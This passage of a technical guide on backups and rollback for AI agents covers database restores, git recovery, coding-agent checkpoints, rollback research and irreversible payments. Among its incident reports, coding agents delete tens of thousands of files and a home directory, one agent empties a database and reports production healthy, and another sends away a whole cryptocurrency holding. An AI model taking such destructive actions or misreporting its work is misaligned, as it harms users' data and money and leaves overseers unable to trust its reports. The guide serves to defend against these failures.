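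On 9 April the engineers proposed recreating the deleted records with their original identifiers. This removed over half of the steps and let many of the others run at the same time, so that a site took about 12 hours. They still had to test the new method before they could rely on it:

| Method | Sites restored | Share of affected users | Dates in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| New site, new identifiers | 112 | 53% | 5 to 14 |
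| Original identifiers | 771 | about 47% | 14 to 17 |

After Atlassian copied the data, more than 450 support engineers helped check the restored sites, and customers then checked them as well. The script had also deleted the contact details and site addresses that Atlassian's support system used to identify customers, so most affected customers could not file a support request in the normal way. A company will have the same problem if it keeps its customer contacts only in the system it may have to restore.

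The amount of lost data was small by comparison. For most customers, Atlassian restored the main stores to five minutes before the deletion, and it reports that no customer permanently lost more than five minutes of data. At first, it restored some databases of 57 customers to earlier points, because staff had retrieved backups by hand without a consistent rule. An audit after the restores found the mistake, and Atlassian recovered the missing data but still had to help those customers apply it. The customers had presumably been working in the restored sites by then, so here too the recovered data had to be merged with newer work.

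Atlassian met its target of losing at most an hour of data but missed its target for recovery time. It had tested recovering from the loss of a whole database and from the deletion of a single site, but neither test resembled this accident. A company that stores many customers' data in one database, as most online services do, should therefore test restoring some customers' data while the other customers keep working. By November, Atlassian had reduced the number of its services that could delete things and was preparing to add a delay before any site is deleted.

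### Corruption that outlasts the backups

Customers reported Atlassian's deletion within minutes. An agent that writes plausible but wrong values may go unnoticed for much longer.

Suppose the online shop from the earlier example backs up its database every night at 02:00 and keeps each copy for 6 days, as Railway's daily schedule does. At 10:00 on day 1, an agent starts a job that tidies up a few hundred customer addresses a day, but a fault in the job removes flat numbers. Parcels begin to come back, and at 10:00 on day 9 someone works out why.

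The shop then has six backups, from days 4 to 9, and all of them contain damaged addresses. The last clean copy, from 02:00 on day 1, expired at 02:00 on day 7. To restore from it, the shop would have had to notice the damage within 5 days and 16 hours, but it took 8 days. The older backups are still worth keeping because they have fewer damaged addresses than the newer ones.

In general, copies must last at least as long as damage might go unnoticed, plus the interval between copies, because the last clean copy may be almost one interval old when the damage begins. If the shop makes daily backups and might not notice damage for eight days, it needs to keep each copy for nine days to be sure of having a clean one.

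Other schedules would have left the shop with a clean copy on day 9, but replacing the live database with it would still lose more than a week of writes:

| What the shop keeps | Newest clean state on day 9 | Writes lost if it replaces the whole database |
|---|---|---|
| Daily copies for 6 days | None | No clean restore possible |
| Weekly copies for a month, the last one made four days before the damage | Four days before the damage | About 12 days |
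| Daily copies for 14 days | 02:00 on day 1 | 8 days and 8 hours |
| A continuous log for at least nine days | 09:59 on day 1 | 8 days and 1 minute |

The continuous log saves eight more hours of writes than daily copies do. Restoring the database to a point before the damage still loses the eight days of writes made between the start of the damage and its discovery. A shop that wants to keep those writes has to repair the live database instead of replacing it.

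### Separating good changes from bad

To repair the live database, an engineer has to restore the clean copy next to it and move only the correct values across. Railway's point-in-time recovery suits this because it creates a second database and leaves the original running, so the engineer can compare the two and copy rows back.

After a dropped schema this is fairly simple, since everything in the clean copy is missing from the live database. After eight days of partial corruption, the two databases differ for good reasons as well as bad ones. Three of the shop's customers show the problem:

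| Customer | Clean copy | Agent wrote | Live database | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 5 Elm Road, Flat 2 | 5 Elm Road | 5 Elm Road | Put the flat number back |
| Ben | 12 Mill Lane, Flat 3 | 12 Mill Lane | 8 High Street | Keep, because he has moved |
| Cleo | 3 Park Road, Flat 1 | Nothing | 3 Park Road | Keep, because she now owns the whole house |

An engineer who copies every address back from the clean copy will undo Ben's and Cleo's changes. Comparing the clean copy with the live database doesn't show which changes to keep, because Ada and Cleo both had a flat number and neither has one now. The engineer can tell them apart only by checking the record of what the agent wrote, and then restores the old value only where the agent changed the address and the live database still contains exactly what the agent wrote.

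That record has to exist before the accident. The shop could set the database to log every change to an address, with the time, the old and new values, and the login that made it. The agent needs its own login for this to work, even if it needs the same permissions as the shop's website, because edits made through a shared login would look the same as the customers' own. The record should also be kept where the agent can't edit it.

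Even with a perfect record, restoring damaged data doesn't correct what other programs have already calculated from it. If the website used the damaged addresses to calculate delivery charges, the orders table will still contain the wrong charges after the addresses are restored. An engineer has to find all such values and decide whether to recalculate them. Researchers have tried to automate this kind of selective undo for agents, but a company today should expect to do much of it by hand.

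Atlassian had many records to restore, but they were clearly separated from the rest because each record belonged either to a deleted site or to a working one. The deleted sites also took no new writes while offline. An agent's mistakes can be scattered among correct values in a single column, so a much smaller database could take longer per record to repair.

### What closer and longer copies cost

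Archiving the log shortens the gap between the last recoverable data and the damage from hours to perhaps a minute or less, and longer retention gives people more time to notice the damage. Storage for both can be cheap. Railway charges $0.015 per gigabyte per month for the buckets where it keeps the archives. At that price, keeping six daily full dumps of a 200-gigabyte database would cost about $18 a month before compression, and keeping thirty would cost about $90.

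A log archive may cost less than thirty dumps and allow restores to much more precise points in time. Railway makes a full base backup every week and a smaller one, with only the changes, every day. It keeps the last four full backups. If the database changes by 5 gigabytes a day and its log grows at the same rate, the archive takes up roughly a terabyte, which costs about $16 a month plus charges for upload traffic. A busy database can produce far more log than that.

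Railway describes the resulting window as roughly four weeks. If it deletes the oldest full backup as soon as it has made a new one, the window would shrink to three weeks each time and then grow back to four. The window starts only with the first base backup after a customer turns the feature on, so turning it on after an accident won't recover the lost data.

A log archive has more ways to fail than a set of separate dumps. If one piece of the log is missing, the company can't restore to any time between that gap and the next base backup. It should test a restore to a randomly chosen time, not only to the latest one. Restoring alongside the live database also means paying for two databases until the merge is finished, and the engineers' time will probably cost far more than the storage.

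An easier way to limit the damage is to notice it sooner. The shop could count each night how many addresses have changed and how many have lost a flat number. If the second count is normally two or three and jumps to 200 on the first night, an engineer can stop the job on day 2, when the clean copy still has five days left and there is only one day of changes to sort through.

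## Git and the checkpoints built into coding agents

In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his working files in 103 seconds, along with the git history stored beside them, where a programmer would normally look for another copy. The post was gone by the time TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported the story on 25 September. News sites repeated the developer's figures, but no outsider seems to have checked them.

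He had asked for eleven repairs to software that analyses historical stock-options data. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, he told the agent to work on copies and leave the original files alone. Ten repairs went well. The eleventh involved replacing an old test copy of the project, which contained 614 junctions, Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another location. These junctions pointed to his live files.

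Centrum.cz's Czech report *AI dostala přístup k počítači* adds that the agent wrote its own Python script to delete the old copy. The script was supposed to avoid following symbolic links, another kind of pointer, but Windows treats junctions differently, so the script followed them and deleted the files they led to. Of the 55,550 files it removed, only 7,332 belonged to the test copy. The agent noticed the mistake itself and told him, "I broke something."

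How much he got back is unknown. DonanımHaber's Turkish report *Yapay zeka, bir geliştiricinin tüm çalışmasını sildi* notes that nobody has shared firm information about the recovery. Commenters suggested file-recovery software and Shadow Copy, a Windows feature that keeps snapshots on the same computer, but none of the reports says whether he tried either.

Most commenters said he should have kept pushing his work to a remote, a copy of the repository on another computer, usually one run by a hosting company such as GitHub. That would have helped with only part of the loss. Git's index, a list of the files it tracks, survived and contained 7,221 paths, so unless he had other repositories, a perfect remote would have held current versions of at most that many files. The other 41,000 or so were either git's own storage files or files that git had never tracked, perhaps including the options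 data.

### How git keeps and purges commits

The script deleted three folders inside `.git`, the hidden folder where git keeps a project's history. Each has a different job:

- `objects` contains the saved contents of files, along with the commits. A commit records the version of every tracked file at one moment, who made it and when, and which commit came before it.
- `refs` contains the branches. A branch is only a pointer to the newest commit in a line of work, and it moves forward with each new commit.
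- `logs` contains the reflog, git's local record of where each branch pointed before and after every move.

A branch is only a pointer, so moving it doesn't delete any commits. Suppose a project has three commits, A, B and C, and its `main` branch points to C. An agent runs `git reset --hard A`, which moves `main` back to A and changes the files to match. The ordinary history now shows only A, but B and C are still in `objects`, and the reflog records the move from C to A. Running `git branch rescue C` creates a new branch called `rescue` that points to C. This also recovers B, because C records B as the commit before it.

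Git eventually deletes commits that no branch leads to. By default, the reflog entry that protects B and C expires after 30 days. Git's garbage collection can then delete them if they are also more than two weeks old. Garbage collection runs automatically after certain commands once enough loose files have built up, so the commits may last much longer than a month, but it isn't safe to rely on that.

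An agent can also skip the waiting period by running `git reflog expire --expire=now --all`, which empties the reflog, and then `git gc --prune=now`, which deletes every object that nothing refers to. Both are legitimate ways to shrink a repository, so an agent told to free disk space might well use them, much as the agents in Kaya and colleagues' experiment deleted an old copy of a table.

The reflog is also local. A fresh clone (a full copy of a repository) starts with an empty reflog, and pushing to GitHub doesn't upload the developer's. People who run several agents at once often give each its own working folder with `git worktree`. Those folders share one set of objects, so they aren't backups of each other.

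### Four files and five accidents

Take the folder with the source code of the online shop from the earlier examples. It contains four files:

- `checkout.py`, which someone committed and pushed yesterday and nobody has changed since.
- `prices.py`, also committed and pushed yesterday, but with two hours of edits that nobody has committed.
- `refunds.py`, a new file that nobody has added to git, so it is untracked.
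- `settings.env`, which holds passwords. The developers told git to ignore it, because a password published in a repository is no longer secret.

What an accident costs depends on the command:

| Accident | Loss | Way to recover it |
|---|---|---|
| `git reset --hard` | The two hours of edits to `prices.py` | None in git, unless someone had staged them with `git add` |
| `git clean -fd` | `refunds.py` | None in git |
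| `git clean -fdx` | `refunds.py` and `settings.env` | None in git |
| A forced push of an older history | Yesterday's commit on the remote; the files in the folder don't change | The local reflog, or any other clone that has the commit |
| Deleting the folder, including `.git` | All four files and the local history | A new clone brings back `checkout.py` and yesterday's `prices.py`, but nothing else |

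`git reset --hard` does more harm if it names an earlier commit, as in the example with A, B and C, because it also removes recent commits from the branch. Those commits are easy to recover, but the uncommitted edits are lost. An agent may run `git reset --hard` and `git clean` together to get a clean starting point.

Staging is a partial exception because `git add` copies a file's contents into `objects` before any commit. A later reset doesn't remove that copy, and `git fsck --lost-found` can retrieve it, although without the file's name, until garbage collection deletes it. A simpler precaution is to commit everything, including new files, to a temporary branch before an agent starts. This takes a few seconds and would have saved everything in the first two rows. It doesn't protect ignored files, which git leaves out by design.

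### A remote the agent can add to but not rewrite

Git's local history isn't an independent backup, because it is stored in the same folder as the code and one deletion can remove both. A snapshot stored with its database has the same weakness. A remote is on another computer, so deleting the folder doesn't affect it. But an agent that writes code usually has credentials for the remote, since it has to push its work there, so it may be able to damage that copy too.

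A git server normally accepts a push only if the new history builds on the old one. A forced push skips that check and replaces the remote branch with the sender's version. If an agent force-pushes from an out-of-date copy, a colleague's newer commits disappear from the branch, and the agent's reflog may not list them because the agent never downloaded them.

GitHub, GitLab and similar hosts let a repository's administrators protect branches, so that the server rejects forced pushes to them and attempts to delete them. Because the server enforces this rule, it holds even when an agent ignores its instructions. An agent can still add a commit that deletes every file in the project, but the previous commit remains and anyone can return to it. This protection is similar to the add-only keys that would have protected PocketOS's dumps.

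An administrator can still turn off branch protection or delete the whole repository. Developers who work alone are normally the administrators of their own projects, and an agent running on their computer may find a token with all their rights. It is safer to give the agent a token that can push code but not change the repository's settings, and to keep the broader token off that machine. Branch protection also covers only the branches named in the rule, and unfinished work is usually on others.

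HYCU, a company that sells backups, says it has catalogued more than 30 ways to destroy, corrupt or alter a repository's data, five of them specific to agents. An HYCU manager quoted in *HYCU Found 30+ Ways to Destroy a Git Repo* (Smith, 2026) calls the mechanisms "almost all classic". The vendor's list doesn't show how often any of these happen, but its examples are still worth trying on a test repository. They include an agent that force-pushes after failing to reorder commits and one that deletes branches it assumes are abandoned.

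### What the agents save by themselves

Many coding agents also save checkpoints so that users can undo an agent's work without knowing git. The table compares four products according to their makers' documentation. Anthropic's documentation dates from September 2026, and Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes*, for the code editor VS Code, dates from November 2026. The documentation for GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI (June 2026), and for Cursor (July 2025) is older, so both products may work differently now.

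| Agent | When it saves | Where | How long | Changes made by shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Before each prompt | On the user's computer | The latest 100 checkpoints in a session, for about 30 days after the last save | Not recorded |
| Agents in VS Code | Before each request | Not stated | Not stated | Not reversed |
| Copilot CLI (June 2026) | At the start of each prompt | Not stated, but it requires a git repository | Until the user rewinds to it or past it; no other limit stated | Restored |
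| Cursor (July 2025) | Automatically, as the agent makes changes | On the user's computer, separate from git | Until an automatic clean-up at an unstated time | Not stated |

The last column matters most for large accidents. When Claude Code changes a file with its own editing tool, the tool can copy the file first because the target is specified in advance. But a shell command is a line of text that the agent passes to the operating system, and it doesn't have to list the files it will affect. Claude Code's rewind feature would have restored little or nothing after the Python script followed the junctions, because the deletion never went through the editing tools.

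If the agent edited a file with its editing tool before changing it with a shell command, rewinding can still restore the earlier copy. Claude Code also usually doesn't record edits by subagents, the helper agents it starts for parts of a task, and it skips files that are links.

Copilot CLI took the opposite approach in June 2026 and saved the state of the whole workspace, which covered shell commands too. Because this takes more storage, the feature had limits. GitHub explained in a companion article that snapshots left out files over 10 megabytes and that users could not rewind if more than 500 files had changed in one step. The deletion of 48,000 files would presumably have far exceeded the second limit. GitHub appears to have since narrowed the feature so that it restores only files Copilot changed. Some research prototypes try to undo the effects of shell commands as well.

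Another limit is how often the agent saves. A checkpoint before each prompt is enough when a prompt leads to two minutes of work. If the agent works for three hours on one prompt and makes a mistake near the end, going back to the checkpoint discards the good work too. Commits made along the way would preserve that earlier work.

None of these copies is independent of the agent. Claude Code's checkpoints are files on the user's computer, and an agent that can run shell commands under the user's login can delete them. The command-line version of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, keeps checkpoints in a separate, hidden git repository and deletes it when the session ends, so they cannot be used to undo damage discovered later. Anthropic and Cursor tell users to keep using git for permanent history.

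### When going back removes work

Restoring a checkpoint replaces files, so it can destroy work. GitHub's documentation from June 2026 warned that a rewind reverted everything after the chosen snapshot, including the user's own edits, and deleted any new file in the workspace, whether or not git tracked it. The rewind also permanently removed the later snapshots, so nobody could undo it. If a developer wrote `refunds.py` by hand in the shop's folder while the agent was working, rewinding the agent's changes to `checkout.py` would also delete `refunds.py`.

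Cursor users have reported losses. In August 2025, one used the restore button, which showed the message "you can always undo this later", but then found no way to undo the restore (*'Restore Checkpoint' permanently destroys change history*). Another complained in *Interrupting the agent mid-work automatically reverts all work done so far* that pressing the stop button had rolled back everything the agent had done. This user had lost important work that way several times, sometimes without noticing until several prompts later. These are individual complaints about particular versions, and they don't show how common the problem was.

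A third report, Dmitry_Razumovskiy's thread *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, describes uncommitted changes vanishing during a session. The reply said that Cursor's checkpoints weren't the cause, since they don't use those git commands, and that another part of the program had probably run them by mistake. It added that the changes should be recoverable, because `git stash` saves changes before removing them from the files. If edits disappear, it's therefore best to run `git stash list` before trying anything else.

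A restore can also appear to succeed without reverting the files. A reply in *Chat Checkpoints don't revert code properly* confirms a bug in which Cursor returned the conversation to the earlier point but left the agent's changes in the files. A user who trusted the conversation would have continued working on damaged code. Running `git status` and `git diff` after a restore shows the actual state of the files. Cursor's cloud sessions have no restore button, which a reply in *Restore Checkpoint not an option* describes as intentional.

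Claude Code had a fault that closely resembles the accident with the junctions. According to Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on it, versions before 2.1.216 "wrote and deleted through links" during a rewind. If a file in the project had become a link to a file elsewhere, undoing the agent's work could have overwritten or deleted the file it pointed to. Newer versions skip links and report how many they skipped. Anthropic doesn't mention any user who lost files this way.

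The best precaution is to save the current state before restoring an earlier one, even if the current state is badly damaged. Copying the whole folder to another location is safest because the copy includes ignored files and `.git`. If the restore then removes too much, the user only has to copy the missing files back.

### Files that need another copy

Git with a protected remote protects source code well if people commit and push often. Checkpoints add short-term protection between commits for edits the agent makes with its own tools. Neither covers files that git is set to ignore. These often include the files that would be hardest to replace, such as a local database, a large set of measurements or a trained model, because they are too big for git or change too often.

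Data outside the project's folder has even less protection, but an agent's commands can reach anything the user's login can. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes how Claude deleted the home directory of a developer, Sebastien Guillemot, in August 2026. Guillemot had asked for a script to clean up the temporary files that agents leave behind. A test confirmed that the script would refuse to delete the home directory, but the test's clean-up step used the same variable name and deleted the directory.

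Guillemot had no daily backup, but he recovered most of his data from git, Nix (a tool that installs software from written descriptions), and the logs of his sessions with agents. Session logs can contain the text of files an agent read or wrote, so they are worth searching after an accident, but they won't contain photographs, databases or anything the agent never opened.

Databases and cloud services need their own restore points. Microsoft says that VS Code checkpoints don't reverse deployments or changes to outside services, and that users should use each service's own recovery controls for those.

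Files on a computer also need an ordinary backup of the whole disk that keeps older versions and includes what git ignores. It should go to storage where the agent's login can't delete anything. A backup drive that stays plugged in isn't enough, because a script can delete files there as easily as in any other folder.

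## Experiments with rollback for AI agents

Commercial coding tools mostly rely on a person to notice a mistake and restore an earlier checkpoint. In several experiments from 2026, researchers let software do this, so that an agent could return to an earlier state in the middle of a task and try again.

GoEX, which Patil and colleagues proposed in 2024, lets people check an agent's actions after they happen. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes GoEX as able to undo some actions and limit the possible damage from others. A later system, STRATUS, groups an agent's repair work into transactions and saves a checkpoint for each. According to *POLAR* (2026), a separate undo agent in STRATUS keeps a list of executed actions and can reverse them, and a severity score determines whether a transaction is kept.

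Experiments on rollback can measure whether agents complete more tasks, whether the system returns exactly to its earlier state, or whether mistakes do less harm to people and their data. These outcomes often occur together, but evidence for one doesn't prove the others.

### One rollback from start to finish

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built a system that saves an agent's files together with its context, which is the text the model works from: its instructions, its earlier messages and the results of its commands. In one test, an agent had to repair Astropy, a software library for astronomers, and produce a catalogue of image files. Six of the files were deliberately malformed so that the library could show it rejected them, and the agent had to leave them unchanged. The rollback went like this:

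1. Save: before each of the model's responses, AgentRewind recorded the context and the state of the files.
2. Act: the agent repaired the library, then ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting. The program overwrote the six malformed files with valid ones.
3. Detect the fault: a checking program rejected the work and described the first requirement that the agent had not met.
4. Restore: the agent chose the checkpoint just before the catalogue step and wrote a note about the wrong setting. AgentRewind ended the session, put the files back and started a new session with the earlier context and the note.
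5. Retry: the agent ran the catalogue program with the right setting and met all ten requirements.

Without AgentRewind, an agent using the same model made the same mistake and tried to repair the damage by creating new malformed files. The library correctly rejected these files, but their contents didn't match the originals. The agent ended up meeting nine of the ten requirements. Another agent restarted from scratch after each failure, which restored the original files but discarded the library repairs, and it had met eight requirements after 26 restarts.

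The full test had 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements that the agent couldn't see. After each attempt, the checking program reported only the first unmet requirement. A run ended in failure when the same requirement came up five times in a row. The table gives the share of tasks completed, averaged over three runs:

| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
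| Continue, with a second model blocking unsafe actions | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Restart from the beginning with notes on past failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

AgentRewind did best with both models, but restarting with notes achieved more than half of AgentRewind's improvement. With the smaller model, the difference in completed tasks between AgentRewind and restarting was not statistically significant.

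An AI agent wrote these tasks by adapting existing test collections, following rules that Zhuang and colleagues set. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a collection made by other researchers, AgentRewind completed 83.1%, compared with 78.7% for continuing, a difference of four tasks. The gain may have been larger on the adapted tasks because they involve long chains of dependent steps, some of which ordinary tools can't reverse.

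A more direct test started from 50 runs that had already failed. The researchers copied each failed state and had one agent that could only continue and another that could rewind work from it. The agents that could rewind completed 15 of the tasks, and the others completed 4.

The researchers also tested AgentRewind with parts removed. When it restored the context but not the files, GPT-5.4 completed 43.9% of the tasks, fewer than the 62.2% it completed with no rewinding. Restoring the files but not the context gave 65.9%. Restoring only the context left the agent working from a description of the files as they were before later changes. The Cursor bug that reverted the conversation but not the code created the same mismatch.

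Removing the notes reduced completion to 51.2%, presumably because the agent repeated its mistakes. Replit's rollback also resets the agent's memory, so after a rollback the owner should tell the agent what went wrong before letting it try again.

AgentRewind restores only some of the files in the project's folder. In the earlier example of the online shop, it would bring back `refunds.py`, the new file that nobody had added to git. It would probably not restore `settings.env` or the project's own git history, because it excludes password files and a top-level `.git` folder. It also does not undo network requests or changes to outside services.

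### A second model that decides when to go back

In AgentRewind, the agent decides whether to rewind. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer, which is a separate call to the same model, makes that decision. The agent can only request a rollback and give a reason. The reviewer also inspects the work every four to eight steps, and sooner if it has doubts.

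If the reviewer approves a rollback, the system then selects a checkpoint. It should be late enough to keep as much good work as possible, but early enough that the obstacle is gone. The system also writes notes for the next attempt and stores them outside the checkpoint so that the rollback doesn't erase them.

The notes have to include the conditions under which something failed. Suppose an agent in a simulated house can't open a drawer because it is standing across the room. If the note is only that the drawer doesn't open, the agent may never try it on the next attempt. The notes also have to describe earlier progress as history, because an agent that picked up a key before the rollback no longer has it afterwards.

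Yu and colleagues tested the system, Rollback-Induced Reflection, with three models on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and questions that require web searches and files. It had the highest success rate in eight of the nine combinations. The results for DeepSeek-V3 on 271 science tasks show what the parts contributed:

| Method | Tasks completed | Rollbacks per task |
|---|---|---|
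| No recovery method | 67.9% | None |
| Notes without rollback | 70.5% | None |
| Rollback without notes | 69.4% | 1.30 |
| Rollback with notes | 76.8% | 0.92 |
| GA-Rollback, an earlier system | 53.5% | 2.91 |

Rollback alone helped very little in this test. GA-Rollback, which checks the work at regular intervals, did worse than having no recovery method, although it rolled back about three times per task. A rival team ran the test, but the results suggest that frequent rollbacks can hurt performance, because each one discards completed work and the agent had at most 100 steps per task.

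The researchers also compared ways of starting a review. The agent completed 73.4% of the science tasks when only it could request reviews, 74.5% when reviews happened only on a fixed schedule, and 76.8% with the full system. The reviewer made the final decision in every case, so the comparison doesn't test whether agents or reviewers make better decisions about going back.

Scheduled reviews should help when an agent doesn't detect the damage it has done. The agent that emptied Wisp's database reported that production was healthy, so it would have had no reason to request a rollback. But a reviewer that runs on the same model and reads the same output is a weak independent check, because it could make the same mistake.

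The way this system restores a state would also be risky outside a simulation. In the household and science tasks, it resets the simulation and replays the agent's earlier actions when no saved copy is available. In a live shop, replaying actions could charge a customer twice. AgentRewind avoids repeating commands by reading their earlier results from a log.

*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lets a user roll back an agent's long-term memory. The system saves the whole memory each time something is added. The user can then describe in ordinary language which state to return to, and the software looks for the matching version. After the rollback, the agent should answer as if it had never learned anything added later. This could help when an agent's notes are wrong, since notes left out of a rollback can carry a false lesson into the next attempt. Restoring the memory doesn't undo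 anything the agent did outside it.

### Undoing one change and keeping later ones

Restoring a checkpoint causes few problems when an agent works alone on a copy of some files. In a live database, it also discards changes customers made after the checkpoint, such as Ben's new address in the shop example, so the engineer there had to undo only the agent's edits.

Sah and colleagues tested this kind of selective undo on agents that change their own harness, the software around the model that contains its settings, prompts and tools. Suppose an agent raises a time limit from 30 to 60 seconds, and a new tool is added later. A selective undo should return the limit to 30 and keep the tool. In each of 300 tasks, the researchers made one change, followed it with a second valid change, and then tried to undo only the first. An attempt succeeded if the first change was gone, the second was intact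 and nothing else was different:

| Method | Second change in a different part of the harness | Second change in the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot of the whole harness | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Snapshot of only what the first change affected | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| Undo program written by a model (EvoUndo) | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

A whole snapshot was bound to score zero on this test, even if it worked correctly, because restoring the old state exactly also removes the second change. The more informative result is that the limited snapshot beat EvoUndo, the researchers' own method. The limited snapshot succeeded in every task where EvoUndo did.

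Even the limited snapshot failed on almost half the tasks when both changes affected the same part. For example, if both changes add an item to the same list, restoring the old list can remove both items.

The change log described earlier would give a company something like a limited snapshot, but the company shouldn't expect the same 100% success rate with a real database. The researchers used a small in-memory model of a harness, with a single later change and no outside services. They also knew exactly what the first change had affected.

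The study also shows that many undo programs failed because the commands they needed were missing. On 600 other tasks, the model wrote 478 changes that did what the task required, but 197 of them came with an undo program that failed the researchers' checks. At first, the programs could use only a limited set of commands. When asked to repair the 197, the model fixed none with general feedback and 38 when told exactly what remained wrong. After the researchers added commands for restoring things like files and list order, it fixed 180 with only general feedback.

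An undo program can also work from one starting state and fail from another. A program that reverses the agent's change by deleting a setting, for instance, will be wrong whenever that setting already existed. In a further test on 300 new tasks, the false positive rate was 16.8% when the researchers checked each undo program from two starting states, and they observed no false positives when they used twenty. But the stricter check also rejected programs that worked almost every time, and the share of tasks that ended with an acceptable undo fell from 49.7% to 35.0%. A company that tests an automated undo only once, on a clean copy of its data, may also overestimate how reliable it is.

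### Making rollback fast

Restoring files doesn't change what a running program has already loaded into memory. If a shop's website has read a price list and an agent then rolls the list back, the website may keep using the wrong prices until someone restarts it. *DeltaBox* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves files and running programs together.

DeltaBox stores files in layers. Every change goes into the top layer, and a checkpoint freezes that layer and adds an empty one above it. Rolling back means switching to the earlier set of layers, without copying any files. To restore a running program, DeltaBox keeps a frozen copy of its process in memory and starts a new process from it. It also writes a copy to disk in the background in case it has to remove the one in memory to make room for others. During a rollback, it switches the files before resuming the program,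 so the program never runs with files from a different moment.

The method is efficient because little changes between steps, on average about 0.005% of the file data and 12% of the memory in the researchers' tests. DeltaBox took 10.83 milliseconds to save a checkpoint and 1.86 milliseconds to restore one. It saved checkpoints while the agent was waiting for the model's next response. On the same work, E2B, an existing system for running agents in isolation, took about 1,072 milliseconds to save and 425 to restore. Copying the files and replaying the agent's actions took 14.2 seconds per restore.

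Dong and colleagues wanted to speed up tree search, in which an agent tries several ways to continue and repeatedly returns to earlier points. Saving and restoring took 39% to 51% of the total time with the existing systems and 1% to 2% with DeltaBox.

The fast saves probably do more to limit damage than the fast restores, because they make it practical to save before every action, not just before every prompt. Restoring in 2 milliseconds would have made little difference in most of the incidents described earlier, where people spent hours or days finding a usable copy or merging records.

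### Completed tasks and reduced harm

The four systems that restore more than an agent's memory differ in who decides to go back, what the researchers measured and how well the saved states are protected:

| System | Who decides to go back | What the tests measured | Could the agent reach the saved states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRewind | The agent, after a checker rejects its work | Completed tasks | Possibly; they are outside the project folder, but the agent can run shell commands |
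| Rollback-Induced Reflection | A reviewer | Completed tasks | Its rollback tool can only send a request; other routes are unclear |
| EvoUndo | The test program | Exact restoration of a modelled harness | Apparently not; changes had to use a fixed set of commands |
| DeltaBox | The search program | Speed | Ordinary file commands change only the top layer |

None of these experiments measured harm directly, for example by counting lost records or hours of disruption. AgentRewind's test comes closest, because 270 of its 640 requirements concern data integrity or the preservation of evidence, such as leaving the six malformed files unchanged. But the main results combine these with the other requirements, so an agent that preserves every file but fails one software test counts as unsuccessful.

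Counting completed tasks can also make a useful safeguard look bad. With GPT-5.4, the strategy that blocked unsafe actions ranked last on this measure, but one of the blocked actions would have rewritten a reference file that the agent was supposed to leave alone. The block may have prevented damage while making the task harder to finish. The low ranking is also weak evidence against prevention in general, because the model that judged the actions was small and the system blocked an action whenever it couldn't interpret that model's answer.

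The experiments also provide little evidence on whether the saved states would survive a destructive agent. AgentRewind keeps them in a separate git repository, which protects them from a command that deletes only the project folder. If the agent runs directly on a developer's computer, a mistake like the deletion that went through the Windows junctions might reach the repository too. Zhuang and colleagues didn't test this. A simple test would be to ask an agent to free disk space and then check whether rollback still works.

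### Does an undo option encourage risk?

People sometimes take more risks when they feel protected, which safety engineers call risk compensation. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) suggest that easy, reliable recovery could have this effect on developers of AI agents. If undoing a mistake takes almost no effort, developers have less reason to build good checks on whether an action is what the user wanted. Bhatia and Neuman offer this as a hypothesis and don't test it.

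Users might react in a similar way, by approving commands without reading them or giving an agent broader permissions. Agents might also behave differently when they know that they can go back, as the ones in these experiments do. Yu and colleagues tell their agent in its instructions that a rollback is "usually cheaper than patching a bad trajectory".

No published experiment appears to have tested whether being able to undo actions makes agents or their users take more risks. The Astropy agents made the same mistake with and without the option to rewind, but one task is not enough to tell whether that option makes such mistakes more common.

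An experiment on agents would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give agents identical tasks, tell half of them that they can undo their actions, and count the destructive commands each group tries. AgentRewind already records every command, so a first comparison might need only existing logs. The comparison should include only commands issued before the first rewind, because agents that rewind get more chances to make mistakes. Researchers could also measure how often users approve a harmful command when the screen mentions an undo option, compared with when it doesn't.

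More risk-taking wouldn't necessarily cancel the benefit of rollback. If rollback reduces the damage from an average accident to a fifth, accidents would have to become five times as common to do as much total damage as before. Risk-taking may even be useful in an isolated copy, where an agent can try something and discard the result. It becomes dangerous if the agent behaves the same way in a system that rollback doesn't cover, or if a user overestimates what rollback can undo.

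## Messages, payments and disclosures that no backup reverses

Users are most likely to overestimate what rollback can undo when an agent's action affects someone outside the company. Restoring a database doesn't bring back money, make anyone forget a message or remove a file from another organisation's computer. What the owner can do then depends on whether and how soon other people cooperate. In three incidents from 2026, an agent sent money, sent messages or obtained information that it should not have. Perfect backups would not have undone the main harm in any of them.

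### Payments

On 22 February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger on X all its holdings of a cryptocurrency, about 52.4 million tokens, when it should have sent about $300 worth. The man had asked for about $320 to treat his uncle's tetanus. The agent's owner, Nik Pash, who works at OpenAI, had built it as an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal assistants, and had given it a wallet containing $50,000. Strangers had then created the cryptocurrency in the agent's name and given the agent 5% of the supply.

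Estimates of the loss vary. Le (2026), in *AI Trading Agent Accidentally Sends Entire $441,780 Memecoin Stack to X User*, uses the market price, while Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* gives roughly $250,000. Nobody could have sold that many tokens at the market price. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, the recipient sold them all within about fifteen minutes and got around $40,000. The price later rose, making the same tokens worth almost $550,000. At that price, the recipient's full proceeds would have bought back less than a tenth of the tokens, even if he had returned the money.

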